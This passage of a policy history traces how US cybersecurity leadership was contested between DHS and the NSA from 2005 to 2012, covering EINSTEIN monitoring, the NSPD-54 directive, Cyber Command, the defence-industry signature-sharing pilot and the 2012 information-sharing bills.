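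"Authority" is a confusing word in this debate because it can mean either rank within DHS or power over other agencies. When GAO wrote in 2005 that the division lacked "organizational authority", it meant that the division ranked too low within DHS. Its officials could not commit the department to anything in talks with companies. DHS cancelled an important cybersecurity event without explanation, and it took almost a year to reply formally to some industry recommendations, although staff had drafted the answers within months. Promoting the director might have fixed this without giving DHS any new power over other agencies.

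DHS's limited legal power over other agencies and companies was a separate problem, which only Congress or the President could fix. The power to order repairs would have let DHS deal with unpatched federal computers, and requiring companies to report attacks would have filled some of the gaps in what it knew. Neither change would have made its warnings faster. The Treasury already reported incidents to US-CERT and still complained about the feedback.

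The division's rank also affected how much attention it got in a department concerned mostly with physical attacks and border security. State officials told GAO in 2005 that DHS treated cybersecurity as secondary to physical security and offered states only limited cybersecurity grants. In January 2008, the DHS centre that analysed threats to infrastructure had assigned 5 percent of its analyst positions to cyber threats. Its director told GAO that physical threats were its main focus, though he had permission to double the number of cyber analysts. In 2004 a congressional subcommittee had proposed raising the head of cybersecurity to the rank of assistant secretary, which would have given cybersecurity a stronger voice in decisions about staff and grants.

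By 2008 DHS had an assistant secretary for cybersecurity and communications, but the division was still one level below that office, and US-CERT was one level below the division. Senior staff kept leaving despite the higher-ranking post. In the year before the 2005 review, DHS had lost the division's director, two other senior cybersecurity managers, and the under secretary and an assistant secretary above them. In 2008 at least six senior staff were leaving the assistant secretary's office, including the division's director, and key management jobs were vacant. Industry representatives said that they lost a trusted contact with each departure, and much of the sharing of sensitive information depended on these relationships.

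The turnover also kept reopening the question of what the division should do. New leaders reassessed and redirected its work when they arrived, according to a former official. Some senior officials wanted US-CERT to monitor all federal networks around the clock. The division's director thought each agency should monitor its own, with US-CERT connecting the information and helping in a crisis.

Better funding, powers or rank could not have fixed every weakness at DHS. GAO had been asking for a way to predict attacks since 2001, when the FBI still ran the warning centre, but no generally accepted method existed. Officials at other agencies and companies told GAO that they also found prediction very hard, so replacing DHS with another agency would not have solved the problem.

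GAO eventually made about 30 recommendations to DHS in six areas of cybersecurity. In 2008, it warned that Bush's new initiative had left US-CERT's future role unclear, especially as DHS had just created a National Cybersecurity Center that reported directly to the Secretary. It recommended that DHS set out who was responsible for what. Of the ten recommendations, DHS rejected only this one, saying it had already written a document defining the roles. The document was still a draft, and DHS could not say when it would be finished.

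## 2008 to 2010: the open contest over who leads

The initiative that GAO's auditors found unclear in 2008 came from a Top Secret presidential directive, the White House's *Cybersecurity Policy* (2008), which George W. Bush signed on 8 January 2008. Officials call it NSPD-54 or HSPD-23, because Bush issued it as both a national security and a homeland security directive. It made DHS the leader in protecting civilian federal networks and gave the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, a supporting role. But it also made the director of national intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, coordinator of the main programme. For the next two years officials argued in public over who was in charge.

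### The directive and the Initiative

On paper, DHS gained a good deal of authority. US-CERT, its warning centre, would manage the points where civilian networks connected to the Internet and run a common system for detecting intruders there. DHS and the budget office would set minimum operating standards for the centres where agencies monitored their own networks. Agency heads had to "respond to DHS direction" on network security, as far as the law allowed.

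That looks like the power to order fixes, but GAO reported six months later that this power was missing. This is probably because Bush could instruct his own departments but Congress had not written the instruction into law. Amit Yoran, who had been the first director of DHS's cybersecurity division, went further in *Reviewing the Federal Cybersecurity Mission* (2009), telling a House subcommittee that the directive was not mandatory without legislation. He overstated the point, since a President can bind his own departments, but a secret order with no statute behind it is hard to enforce against a reluctant agency.

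The directive also launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a set of 12 projects that FCW's *Intelligence community assesses cyber threat* (2009) describes as "multibillion-dollar". They included cutting the number of federal Internet connections, monitoring the rest, protecting classified networks, training specialists and checking the supply chain for tampered equipment. The intelligence director had to report progress to the President at least every quarter. Yoran said that the intelligence director's office had conceived the programmes. Mike McConnell, who headed the office at the time, was a former director of the NSA.

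A new National Cybersecurity Center inside DHS would connect six existing centres and share their information. DHS ran only one of the six, US-CERT. The rest belonged to the FBI, the NSA, the military and the intelligence agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security chose the new centre's director but needed the Secretary of Defense's agreement. The director could require the agencies to consult one another, but he could not give them orders or compel them to agree.

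The secrecy made all of this harder to check. Yoran complained that even members of Congress had not received copies of the plan. EPIC sued for the directive, and the NSA released it in June 2014, after nearly five years of litigation (EPIC, *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*). Aftergood (2014) pointed out in *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy* that most of the text had been unclassified all along.

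### How EINSTEIN worked

EINSTEIN, the DHS system that monitors traffic entering and leaving civilian federal networks, was the part of the Initiative that affected citizens most directly. It came in three versions, and the privacy objections grew with each one. Suppose an attacker emails a tax office employee a document containing hidden malicious code.

EINSTEIN 1, which DHS started using in 2004, would record that a computer at a certain address had contacted the tax office's mail server, along with the time, the type of connection and the amount of data. It would not read the email, so the record would show about as much as an itemised phone bill shows about a call. US-CERT held the records, and its analysts might notice later that the same address had contacted five other agencies, or that a tax office computer had started sending large files abroad at night, but by then the attacker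 would be inside. Agencies could choose whether to take part in EINSTEIN 1.

EINSTEIN 2 does scan the contents of the email. A sensor at the agency's Internet connection temporarily copies the traffic and compares it with signatures, which are known patterns of malicious traffic. If the document matches one, the sensor alerts US-CERT, which keeps the alert and the traffic that triggered it. US-CERT took its signatures from public and commercial sources, other agencies and its own analysis. The system does not block anything, so the employee can still open the document, and it misses any attack that nobody has yet described.

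In January 2008, Bush ordered DHS to install this upgrade, EINSTEIN 2, by the end of the year. The government had thousands of Internet connections, and putting a sensor on each would have been expensive, so his directive also required the budget office to plan a large reduction in connections by June. DHS missed the deadline for full coverage, and during Obama's presidency it was still telling a House committee that it "continues to deploy" EINSTEIN 2.

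EINSTEIN 3 sits in the path of the traffic, where it can block the email before it arrives. The directive had asked for a plan for "active response sensors", and the NSA had already developed such technology to defend military networks. The NSA also had signatures that DHS could not get elsewhere, because the agency had spied on foreign attackers and seen their tools. According to a White House summary of the Initiative published in March 2010, DHS would adapt these signatures for its own system. DHS would operate the system and hold the data, and it could send the NSA alerts without message content.

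Many of the NSA's signatures were classified because an attacker who learned that the NSA recognised a piece of his code would change it, and might also work out how the NSA had found it. But secret signatures need secure equipment and staff with clearances, which slows the work. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a secret signature picked out malicious code or something about the people writing the messages. DHS tested the design with one agency and an Internet provider in 2010 and later paid providers to do the filtering. GAO eventually found large gaps in what EINSTEIN could detect.

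### The legal opinions

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, approved EINSTEIN 2 on 9 January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration. Obama's appointees reached the same conclusion on 14 August. Both opinions covered EINSTEIN 2, which detects attacks, but not the blocking in EINSTEIN 3.

Federal employees were the simple case. If they continue past a log-on notice saying the government may monitor their agency's network, they have no reasonable expectation of privacy there, so the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches doesn't protect them from the scan. The lawyers made their approval conditional on agencies using such notices or written agreements with their staff.

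A citizen who emails the tax office has seen no notice and given no consent. The lawyers reasoned that someone who sends a message takes the risk that the recipient will share it, so the employee's consent was enough. The federal wiretap law similarly allows interception when one party to a communication consents. The lawyers applied the same reasoning to messages sent to an employee's personal account if the employee read them at work, even when the sender did not know that the recipient worked for the government.

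They added that even if the scan were a search, it would be reasonable, because the government has a strong interest in protecting its networks and the system looked only for signs of attack.

The argument about outsiders is the weakest part, because EINSTEIN scans a message before the employee receives it. The employee's freedom to share a message after it arrives does not obviously permit the government to scan it on the way. The argument still has some force, since a person who writes to the tax office expects an official to read the message, and a machine looking for malicious code intrudes less than the official does. The opinions permitted the scanning but did not settle which agency should do it. Their reasoning about consent would have applied about equally to the NSA and DHS, so the choice between them remained political.

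### Blair makes the case for the NSA

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, became Obama's first director of national intelligence in January 2009. At the House Intelligence Committee's *Annual Threat Assessment Hearing* (2009) on 25 February, Representative James Langevin asked him where the government should house cybersecurity. Langevin, who had overseen DHS's work for two years as a subcommittee chairman, thought DHS was the wrong place. He wanted the White House to coordinate cybersecurity, with power over policy and budgets.

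Blair answered that DHS was "finding its footing" and that the NSA had "the greatest repository of cyber talent". He wanted the government to use that talent to protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure as well as military and intelligence systems. He reasoned that the NSA's own hacking taught it what foreign hackers would try against American networks.

Blair acknowledged that some Americans distrusted the NSA. It was both an intelligence agency and a military one, which he called "two strikes out" in their eyes. He also mentioned the "FISA issues". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally requires a warrant to intercept Americans' communications for intelligence purposes, but after September 2001 Bush had the NSA intercept some of Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The press revealed this in 2005. Blair said the agencies operated under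 strict rules and punished people who broke them. He asked the committee to help find a form of oversight that the public would trust.

Later accounts made Blair's testimony sound bolder than it was. EPIC's *Cybersecurity Czar Steps Down, Warns of Growing NSA Influence* (2009) reported that he had said the NSA should be responsible for network security. He had asked for a larger NSA role, with better supervision, but had not proposed taking the lead away from DHS. Still, he thought the NSA had most of the talent and DHS was finding its footing, which is close to saying that the NSA should lead.

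The same hearing showed how hard the oversight would be. Representative Rush Holt asked Blair whether it had been appropriate not to brief members of Congress about Bush's domestic surveillance. Blair said he would rather talk about the future. When Holt pressed him, he said he knew of no intelligence activity that should be kept from everyone in Congress.

### Beckstrom resigns

On 5 March, eight days after Blair's testimony, Rod Beckstrom resigned after a year as director of the National Cybersecurity Center. *Cybersecurity Chief Resigns* (Gorman, 2009) describes him as a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Wired published his resignation letter to Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security.

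He complained first that the centre had received only five weeks of funding in the past year because of "roadblocks" inside DHS and at the budget office. Digital Trends' *Cybersecurity Chief Quits And Blasts The NSA* quotes the complaint. Bush was president for most of that year, so the new administration could fairly say it had inherited the problem.

His more serious charge was that the NSA "effectively controls DHS cyber efforts", a passage that Rich Cooper, who blogged on homeland security, reproduced in full. Beckstrom listed three means of control:

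- detailees, who are employees on loan from another agency
- "technology insertions", meaning NSA technology placed in DHS's work
- a proposal to move his centre, and the DHS directorate responsible for cybersecurity, to an NSA site at Fort Meade, Maryland

Beckstrom acknowledged that the NSA was critically important for intelligence, but he thought its dominance of cybersecurity was "a bad strategy". He wrote that intelligence officers and people who run networks had very different cultures. Beckstrom also saw significant "threats to our democratic processes" if any one organisation handled all top-level government network security and monitoring, directly or indirectly. He wanted a credible civilian agency that worked with the NSA but was not under its control.

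His objection to a single monitor would hold whatever the NSA's record, and it would apply to DHS too if DHS watched every government network. An organisation that saw every department's traffic, including correspondence with Congress and the police, could learn a great deal about the politicians who oversee it, and nobody else would have the access needed to catch it misbehaving.

The claim about detailees came from a man who had just lost a fight over his budget, so he was not a neutral witness, but Yoran's testimony five days later gives it some support. Yoran said that US-CERT reported to an official on loan from the Secret Service, who reported to another on loan from "NSA/Navy", and that all the special assistants around the acting assistant secretary were also NSA detailees. US-CERT had fewer than 20 government employees and $67 million of the $355 million that DHS was spending on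 cybersecurity. These facts show that NSA staff held many of the important posts, but not that they took instructions from the NSA. Yoran gave no example of a detailee turning a decision in the NSA's favour.

### What each side had to answer

Nobody prominent in the dispute denied that the NSA had better people than DHS. Yoran called Blair "absolutely correct" on that point and accused DHS of "administrative incompetence and political infighting". Bennie Thompson, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, agreed that the NSA housed most of the government's talent. Yet both opposed putting the NSA in charge of civilian cybersecurity. In the committee's *Reviewing the Federal Cybersecurity Mission* (2009), Thompson took up Beckstrom's call for a civilian capability that the NSA did not control.

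The case for the NSA was largely that the government could not wait for DHS to build a team. DHS had been trying since 2003 and still could not fill its posts. When a congressional committee asked how it would find qualified people quickly, the first method the Department of Homeland Security (2009) listed was advertising on the government's jobs website. Meanwhile, foreign hackers were copying data from federal networks on a scale that Langevin called "absolutely stunning". Cooper agreed with Beckstrom's description of the situation but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that until DHS could build a full-strength team, the administration had to use people who could do the work, and they were at the NSA.

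The civilian side replied that skill at spying on attackers does not make an agency good at defending their victims. Yoran gave the example of deciding what to do after finding an intruder. The people who run the network want to remove him and restore their systems. An intelligence agency may want to leave him there to learn who he is, what he's after and which other networks he has entered. Both aims are legitimate, but Yoran thought it "a clear conflict of interest" for the people who collect intelligence to decide when to warn the defenders. The conflict of missions can therefore arise even when no secret software flaw is involved.

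Yoran had evidence that secrecy was already getting in the way. Intelligence agencies had classified some of the Internet addresses that attackers used, so defenders without clearances could not block them. He also thought the Initiative spent too much on central monitoring and too little on the agencies themselves. The Centers for Disease Control, which held information on anthrax and other biological threats, could not properly investigate its own security incidents, and its cybersecurity budget was due to fall by 37 percent that year. Yoran ran a company that sold monitoring technology to the government, and he wanted the government to stay out of product development, so he had a commercial interest in part of his argument, though the CDC example does not depend on that interest.

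The civilian case also had a weakness, because people had been recommending since 2005 that DHS be fixed. Yoran wanted US-CERT to have more staff, more money and a single civilian head, and he wanted the cyber mission to report directly to the Secretary. These proposals were reasonable, but Congress and two Secretaries had heard similar ones before, and the privacy argument for civilian leadership did not explain how to remove intruders from networks.

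The two sides differed most over whether DHS could borrow the NSA's expertise without handing over control. Beckstrom thought the arrangement had already given the NSA control. If he was right, lending staff can shift authority without anyone announcing it, even though it looks like an easy compromise between expertise and authority. The obvious safeguard was for DHS to have enough capable staff of its own to question the advice of people on loan from the NSA, but in 2009 it didn't.

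### The NSA's denial and the White House review

Lieutenant General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, answered the charge on 21 April 2009 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting in San Francisco. He said the NSA did not want to run cybersecurity for the whole government. He said the job was too big for one agency, and that he wanted the NSA to provide technical support as part of a team with DHS.

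Many people doubted Alexander, but he may have been sincere, and his statement does not contradict Beckstrom's. An agency that supplies the staff, signatures and equipment has a lot of influence over the result, while the lead agency takes the blame when something goes wrong, so someone in Alexander's position had little reason to want the lead role.

By then the White House was conducting a 60-day review of federal cybersecurity, which Obama had ordered and Melissa Hathaway led from the National Security Council. She had coordinated the Initiative from the intelligence director's office under Bush, so she knew it well but was not fully independent. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the House subcommittee, asked that the review set out each agency's role, including the NSA's, and explain how the White House would coordinate the agencies' policies and budgets.

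Obama published the *Cyberspace Policy Review* on 29 May 2009. It concluded that many agencies had overlapping responsibilities and none had enough authority to settle conflicts between them. It mainly recommended appointing a cybersecurity official in the White House, supported by a directorate that would include a privacy official. Obama promised that the government would not monitor private networks or Internet traffic. He filled the White House post that December.

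The review avoided choosing between DHS and the NSA. A White House coordinator could settle disputes between departments but had no engineers, and it was still undecided which agency would do the daily work. Obama also kept the Initiative, including EINSTEIN 3, which depended on the NSA. In June Blair was still arguing that the government had to convince people it could improve security and protect civil liberties, according to Bain (2009), in *DNI*.

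DHS denied that there was a fight. Nextgov's *Agencies struggling over control of cybersecurity overblown, says DHS* (2009) quotes Philip Reitinger, the new head of DHS's cybersecurity work, calling it "an interagency effort". Napolitano had put Beckstrom's old centre under Reitinger, so it no longer reported directly to the Secretary. The change may have simplified management, but it also lowered the rank of the one body Bush had created to coordinate the six centres.

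### Cyber Command

The military's role in cybersecurity grew while the civilian side reorganised. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, which would defend military networks and carry out military operations in cyberspace. The NSA's director would lead it from Fort Meade. Alexander took command in May 2010, with a promotion to four-star general, and Cyber Command became fully operational that autumn.

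The shared leadership was practical because spying on a network and damaging it require much the same access, tools and people, most of which were already at the NSA. A separate command would have needed years to build its own. Sharing a leader also let one officer settle disputes between spies who wanted to keep their access to an enemy network and soldiers who wanted to use that access to attack.

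Cyber Command made the NSA a more awkward protector of civilian computers, though. Blair had said that being both an intelligence and a military body counted against the agency, and now its director also led a fighting command. Alexander told senators at his confirmation hearing in April 2010 that DHS was responsible for civilian government networks and that the new command's job was to secure the military's. He described the law accurately, but Cyber Command gave the Defense Department a larger organisation than DHS could offer in an emergency.

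### The 2010 memorandum

Napolitano and Gates signed a memorandum of agreement in September 2010, and their departments published it the next month. The departments agreed to share people, equipment and facilities, plan together and coordinate their daily operations.

DHS would send a senior official to Fort Meade to serve as its director of cybersecurity coordination and represent the department at Cyber Command. DHS privacy officers and lawyers would work there too, so that the civilian side could raise objections while plans were still forming. In return, the NSA would place a team of specialists in DHS's new operations centre, the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, and Cyber Command would send a support team. DHS would also have a regular way to ask the NSA for technical help.

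The memorandum improved on the arrangement Beckstrom had described. In 2009 NSA staff worked inside DHS's chain of command, and DHS had no matching presence at the NSA. Under the memorandum, NSA staff in the operations centre openly represented the NSA, and DHS had its own representation at Fort Meade. DHS did not have to move whole offices there, as the earlier proposal would have required. The exchange was still lopsided. The first person DHS sent to represent it was Michael Brown, a serving Navy rear admiral. He may have been the best person for the job, but DHS had again relied on the military for a senior cybersecurity official.

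The sums were also small. SLDinfo's *DHS Grapples with Cyber Threats* (2011) reproduces the department's fiscal 2012 budget request, which included $1.3 million to coordinate operations and work with the NSA at Fort Meade. That would pay for a liaison office but would not give DHS the skills to work without the NSA.

The memorandum did not change either department's legal powers. Other decisions had strengthened DHS's position, especially in July 2010, when the budget office gave it day-to-day oversight of civilian agencies' compliance with the 2002 information security law. By the end of 2010, the five functions for civilian federal networks stood as follows.

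| Function | Formal holder | The NSA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | NIST and the Secretary of Commerce; DHS for agencies' operations centres | Advice, mainly on encryption |
| Inspect | DHS, by monitoring traffic through EINSTEIN and checking agencies' compliance | Technology and signatures for EINSTEIN 3 |
| Receive and share information | DHS's operations centre | Foreign threat intelligence, and a team in the centre |
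| Order fixes | DHS, on the President's instruction but without a statute | None |
| Respond to incidents | The affected agency, with help from US-CERT | Technical help when DHS asked for it |

DHS formally held three of the five functions. Commerce held most of the standards work, and each agency still handled its own incidents. The NSA contributed to every function except ordering fixes. The memorandum therefore settled only who formally led civilian federal networks, which Bush's directive had already done. It added working relationships that could survive a change of Secretary better than a personal understanding between two officials could.

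It settled much less about privately owned infrastructure, where neither department had much power to start with. Nextgov's *Cyber Bill Wouldn't Change NSA Power-Sharing Agreement* (2012) reported that in February 2012 Napolitano was asking Congress for legislation to make DHS, not the Pentagon, responsible for national cybersecurity, while assuring people that cooperation with the NSA would continue. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes government documents, holds a letter, apparently from Senator John McCain that year, with questions about who should defend critical infrastructure, including whether DHS could currently protect the country's interests in cyberspace without the NSA's involvement.

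## 2010 to 2012: should the NSA help defend private companies?

Foreign hackers were also stealing from private companies, and the 2010 memorandum between DHS and the Defense Department did little to protect those companies. Over the next two years, the Defense Department tested a way to share the NSA's knowledge of the hackers with companies. Meanwhile, Congress debated whether companies should send their own data to the government, and which agency should receive it.

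### Perfect Citizen

On 8 July 2010 the Wall Street Journal reported that the NSA was starting a programme called Perfect Citizen to detect attacks on critical infrastructure. EPIC's *Perfect Citizen* summarises the story. Sensors in company and agency networks would react to unusual activity but would not monitor the computers persistently. Raytheon, a defence contractor, had won a classified contract worth up to $100 million. The Journal also obtained an internal Raytheon email with the line "Perfect Citizen is Big Brother". A Defense Department official told the paper that the programme would intrude on privacy no more than traffic cameras did.

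The NSA denied most of this within a day. Its spokeswoman, Judith Emmel, called the story inaccurate in a statement that appears in Marketplace's *The NSA speaks* (2010). She said the contract paid for research into vulnerabilities that would help the NSA understand threats to national security networks, and did not involve monitoring communications or placing sensors on utility companies' systems. But she said it would be inappropriate to confirm or deny every allegation, so readers couldn't tell which parts of the story the agency accepted.

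EPIC requested the records, and the documents the NSA eventually released mostly support Emmel's account. The agency issued the statement of work in September 2009 and awarded Raytheon a contract of up to five years in June 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Documents Detail NSA's Perfect Citizen Cybersecurity Work*. eWEEK's *NSA Documents on 'PerfectCitizen' Program Raise Many More Questions* reports that the NSA wanted bidders who could find weaknesses in the control systems that automate power utilities, which is vulnerability research, as Emmel had said. However, the NSA blacked out parts of the documents as Top Secret, so they don't show whether it also planned the sensors the Journal described.

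Even as the NSA described it, the programme raised the conflict of missions, because a flaw in an American power station's controller may also be a way into a foreign station that uses the same equipment. Emmel's statement dealt with monitoring, which had caused the outcry, and didn't mention what the NSA would do with any weaknesses it found.

### How the 2011 pilot worked

In 2011 the Defense Department ran the Defense Industrial Base pilot for companies that make weapons and other military equipment, testing a design that needed no NSA equipment on a company's network. According to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, said intruders had taken terabytes of data from such companies over the previous decade, including material on aircraft electronics and satellite communications.

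The Defense Department gave classified threat indicators to the companies' Internet providers, such as AT&T. An indicator might be the name of a website that a foreign group used, or a string of code from its malicious software. The providers turned the indicators into signatures, the kind of pattern EINSTEIN used on government networks, and applied them to the traffic of companies that had volunteered. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National Cyber Security Division* (2012) describes the providers' two defences.

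Suppose a foreign group emails an engineer at a missile manufacturer. If the message matches a signature, the provider quarantines it before it reaches her. If it gets through and she clicks on a link, her computer has to look up the website's numerical address. The provider recognises the name as malicious and blocks the connection, typically by returning a harmless address. This technique, called sinkholing, can also help after a break-in, because malicious software often has to look up the address of whoever controls it.

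The providers did the filtering, so the NSA could contribute what it knew without reading the companies' mail. Privacy groups still had doubts. EPIC cited a June 2011 Washington Post report that described the programme as monitoring all traffic from certain providers to the participating contractors, and sued for records to find out whether the pilot complied with federal wiretap laws. The Justice Department had also worried about whether it did.

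### What the evaluation counted

The pilot was the only direct test of how much the NSA's signatures added to what companies already had. In August 2011, about halfway through the planned 90 days, Lynn said that about 20 companies were taking part, and that the pilot had already provided hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions.

Carnegie Mellon University then evaluated the pilot for the Defense Department, with less impressive results. ExecutiveGov, relying on the Washington Post's account, reported that 17 defence companies had taken part and that the evaluation covered 52 detected cases of malicious activity. Only two of those came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. Senator Carl Levin, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave a similar summary in its *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic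 Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012). He added that in many cases the companies had caught advanced attacks using methods that did not rely on signatures and that the NSA probably didn't know about.

Lynn's figures are hard to reconcile with the evaluation's. He may have counted every blocked message or connection while the evaluators grouped them into cases. He may also have meant signatures that were new to the government, since he said "we". Either way, hundreds of signatures do little for a company that already has most of them.

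Two cases out of 52 is too little data for a precise estimate. If the 52 were a random sample of attacks, the true share that only the NSA could catch could plausibly be anywhere from half a percent to about 13 percent. They weren't a random sample, and the selection could have biased the result in either direction. Large defence contractors have some of the best security teams in private industry, so a small water company would probably have gained more. The evaluators also thought the programme could help companies with weaker defences. On the other hand, the NSA follows foreign spies, who want weapons designs, so its signatures should have been more relevant to these companies than to almost anyone else.

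The count also treats all cases as equal, though stopping one theft of a fighter jet's design could justify the whole programme. Nobody could count attacks that both the NSA and the companies missed. The pilot tested only the signatures that the NSA agreed to share, and only two ways of using them. It didn't measure the value of the NSA's advice, or of a warning that a particular foreign group is about to attack a particular company.

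The evaluation undermines a common assumption in the debate, that the NSA had a large stock of secret signatures and that companies would be much safer with access to them. It doesn't show that the NSA had little to offer. It also bears on EINSTEIN 3, whose main attraction was access to the same kind of signature, though it may apply less there because civilian agencies had weaker defences than Lockheed Martin.

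General Alexander, who still headed both the NSA and Cyber Command, told Levin's committee in March 2012 that the evaluation came early in the pilot. He said the government and industry each saw signatures that the other didn't, and that their discussions had improved since. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better* reports that he acknowledged initial shortcomings and said the department had applied the lessons. That was a fair reply about a first attempt, but he described better cooperation and gave Levin no newer count. A week earlier, Representative Michael Conaway had asked how anyone knew that the companies didn't already have the information the government was protecting. The House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012) records Alexander's reply that he could answer more easily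 in a classified setting.

### DHS takes over the pilot

In January 2012 DHS took over the relationship with the Internet providers, while the Defense Department kept its agreements with the contractors. US-CERT would now send the indicators, including some from the Defense Department. It tested them on a trial EINSTEIN sensor to see whether they flagged harmless traffic.

The rules on what providers could report to the government were fairly strict. When a signature matched something on a contractor's network, the provider told the contractor. The provider could tell US-CERT about the match only if the contractor agreed, and that report could not contain personal information. US-CERT could pass the report to the Defense Department. Federal agencies that joined had to accept fuller reporting. The indicators could include personal details, such as an email address an attacker had used, and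 US-CERT's analysts were supposed to delete any personal details unrelated to the threat.

This arrangement put into practice the compromise debated in 2009. The NSA supplied knowledge, DHS ran the programme and private companies handled the traffic. It worked partly because nearly all the information went from the government to the companies, so it required little trust in the NSA.

### Sending data the other way

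Alexander told the senators that the NSA had once seen, on foreign networks, an adversary trying to take about three gigabytes of data from a defence contractor. Staff then had to contact the company through ordinary channels, which he compared to sending a letter by post. He also wanted companies to report attacks to the government, because they would sometimes see an attack first. He compared an unreported attack to a missile that no radar had picked up, and said the government couldn't stop it.

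He said he did not want the NSA or the military inside private networks. Companies would watch their own systems and alert the government in real time, like neighbours who see someone breaking into a bank. *DOD Needs Industry's Help to Catch Cyber Attacks, Commander Says* (Daniel, 2012) reports that he supported a law requiring companies to report attacks, but in his testimony he spoke mostly about letting them share information.

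Companies complained that the law made sharing risky. Federal wiretap and privacy statutes let a communications provider disclose customers' messages to protect its own property, but were much less clear about whether it could do so to protect someone else's. A company might also fear lawsuits from customers or an antitrust case over its dealings with competitors. Almost everyone in Congress who worked on the subject agreed that some legal protection for sharing made sense, but they disagreed about who should receive the data and what the government could do with it.

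Congress considered three competing bills on this question in 2012. Mike Rogers and Dutch Ruppersberger, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, sponsored the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA). Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, who led the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced the Cybersecurity Act in February and rewrote it in July. John McCain and other senior Senate Republicans introduced the SECURE IT Act in March.

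| Bill | Who could receive company data | What the government could use it for | Security standards for infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPA, as the House passed it | Any federal agency, including the NSA, with a copy to DHS's operations centre | Cybersecurity, computer crimes, preventing death or serious injury, protecting children, and national security | None |
| Lieberman-Collins, February | Exchanges that DHS would designate, with no firm bar on military ones | Cybersecurity, and evidence of any crime | Compulsory for the most critical systems |
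| Lieberman-Collins, July | Civilian exchanges only | Cybersecurity, computer crimes, imminent danger of death or serious injury, and serious threats to children | Voluntary, with incentives |
| SECURE IT | Several existing federal centres, including those of the NSA, Cyber Command and DHS | Cybersecurity, national security, and the serious crimes for which police can get a wiretap | None |

All of these bills would have protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information within the rules. CISPA and SECURE IT had the strongest support among people who wanted few conditions on companies.

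### McCain's case for the NSA

McCain argued for the NSA more bluntly than the agency's own director did. At the March hearing he said few people would deny that the NSA and Cyber Command, not DHS, were the most capable of guarding against cyber threats. He argued that the main threats came from abroad, where the NSA gathered intelligence, and that attacks happened in milliseconds, so another layer of bureaucracy could only slow the response. Cyber Command already had nearly 13,000 people, counting the units that the armed services contributed, and McCain asked why it should not have the responsibility.

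He also said that anyone who had been through an airport had "no confidence in the technological capabilities" of DHS. This was a poor argument, since airport screeners have nothing to do with US-CERT. GAO's two reviews of DHS's cyber division would have been better evidence.

Conaway made a related point in the House, saying nobody would put the air defence command that watches for missiles under a civilian agency and have that agency tell the Pentagon what to launch. The comparison is persuasive about speed, but it leaves out privacy. Missile radar collects nothing about the people beneath it, while warning of a cyber attack may consist of an email, a customer's address or a record of who visited a website, and most of the people in those records have done nothing wrong.

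Alexander declined McCain's offer. He wanted DHS to lead on helping civilian agencies and critical infrastructure withstand attacks, the FBI on crime and domestic intelligence, and the Defense Department on defending the country against an attack from abroad. When Levin asked whether he wanted any legal powers beyond those in the administration's proposal or the Lieberman-Collins bill, he said no. His reasons were partly practical, since he didn't want to reassign people from watching foreign networks to setting up civilian ones. Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defense, likewise told the House that DHS was the lead agency and that her department would support DHS as it would after a hurricane.

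McCain stressed that his bill gave the NSA and Cyber Command no new authorities. That was true in the sense that neither could order a company to do anything. But companies could have sent customers' data straight to either of them, with legal protection, and both could have used it for national security. Privacy groups were worried about the NSA getting this information.

### What the privacy groups objected to

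The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups campaigned against CISPA in April 2012. The Center had negotiated with the bill's sponsors and acknowledged progress, though supporters of the bill often described the groups as opposed to sharing information about threats. The Center opposed the final version because Internet data could still go directly to the NSA and because the government could use the data for national security purposes unrelated to cybersecurity.

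Suppose a water company finds malicious software in an email and sends the government the message, the sender's address and records of everyone who received it. If the data goes to a DHS centre that can use it only for cybersecurity, analysts can extract the software's signature, warn other water companies and delete the names, leaving nobody much worse off. If the same data goes to the NSA and "national security" is a permitted use, the agency can keep the records and search them later for people with foreign contacts. The company would then have helped to build an intelligence file on its customers without a warrant.

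The groups cared about who received the data, not only how it was used, because limits on use are hard to enforce when the work is secret. Outsiders can check a civilian agency more easily. When DHS took over the contractor pilot, it published a privacy assessment detailing what it would collect and delete. The NSA had answered questions about Perfect Citizen with one short statement. The contrast isn't perfect, since the Defense Department had published an assessment of a wider programme that covered the original pilot. But the NSA's warrantless interceptions after 2001 had stayed secret for about four years, and few people thought DHS could have hidden something similar for as long.

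Sending the information to a civilian agency would not have been enough without limits on how the government could use it. The 1999 plan for FIDNET failed largely because its civilian operator would have passed evidence to the FBI. The February version of Lieberman-Collins had a similar weakness, because it allowed the government to pass on evidence of any crime. If a company had voluntarily disclosed customers' messages, the police could have obtained evidence that would normally have required a warrant.

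The July rewrite is the best evidence that the groups did not object to sharing itself. Al Franken, Richard Durbin and several other senators negotiated changes that sent company data only to civilian agencies, narrowed the permitted uses, required reports from inspectors general and let people sue the government for deliberate violations. The ACLU welcomed these changes even though companies could still send customer information to the government without a court order. The groups still had some objections, mainly to a separate section that gave companies broad powers to monitor users and take countermeasures. Franken and Rand Paul proposed deleting that section.

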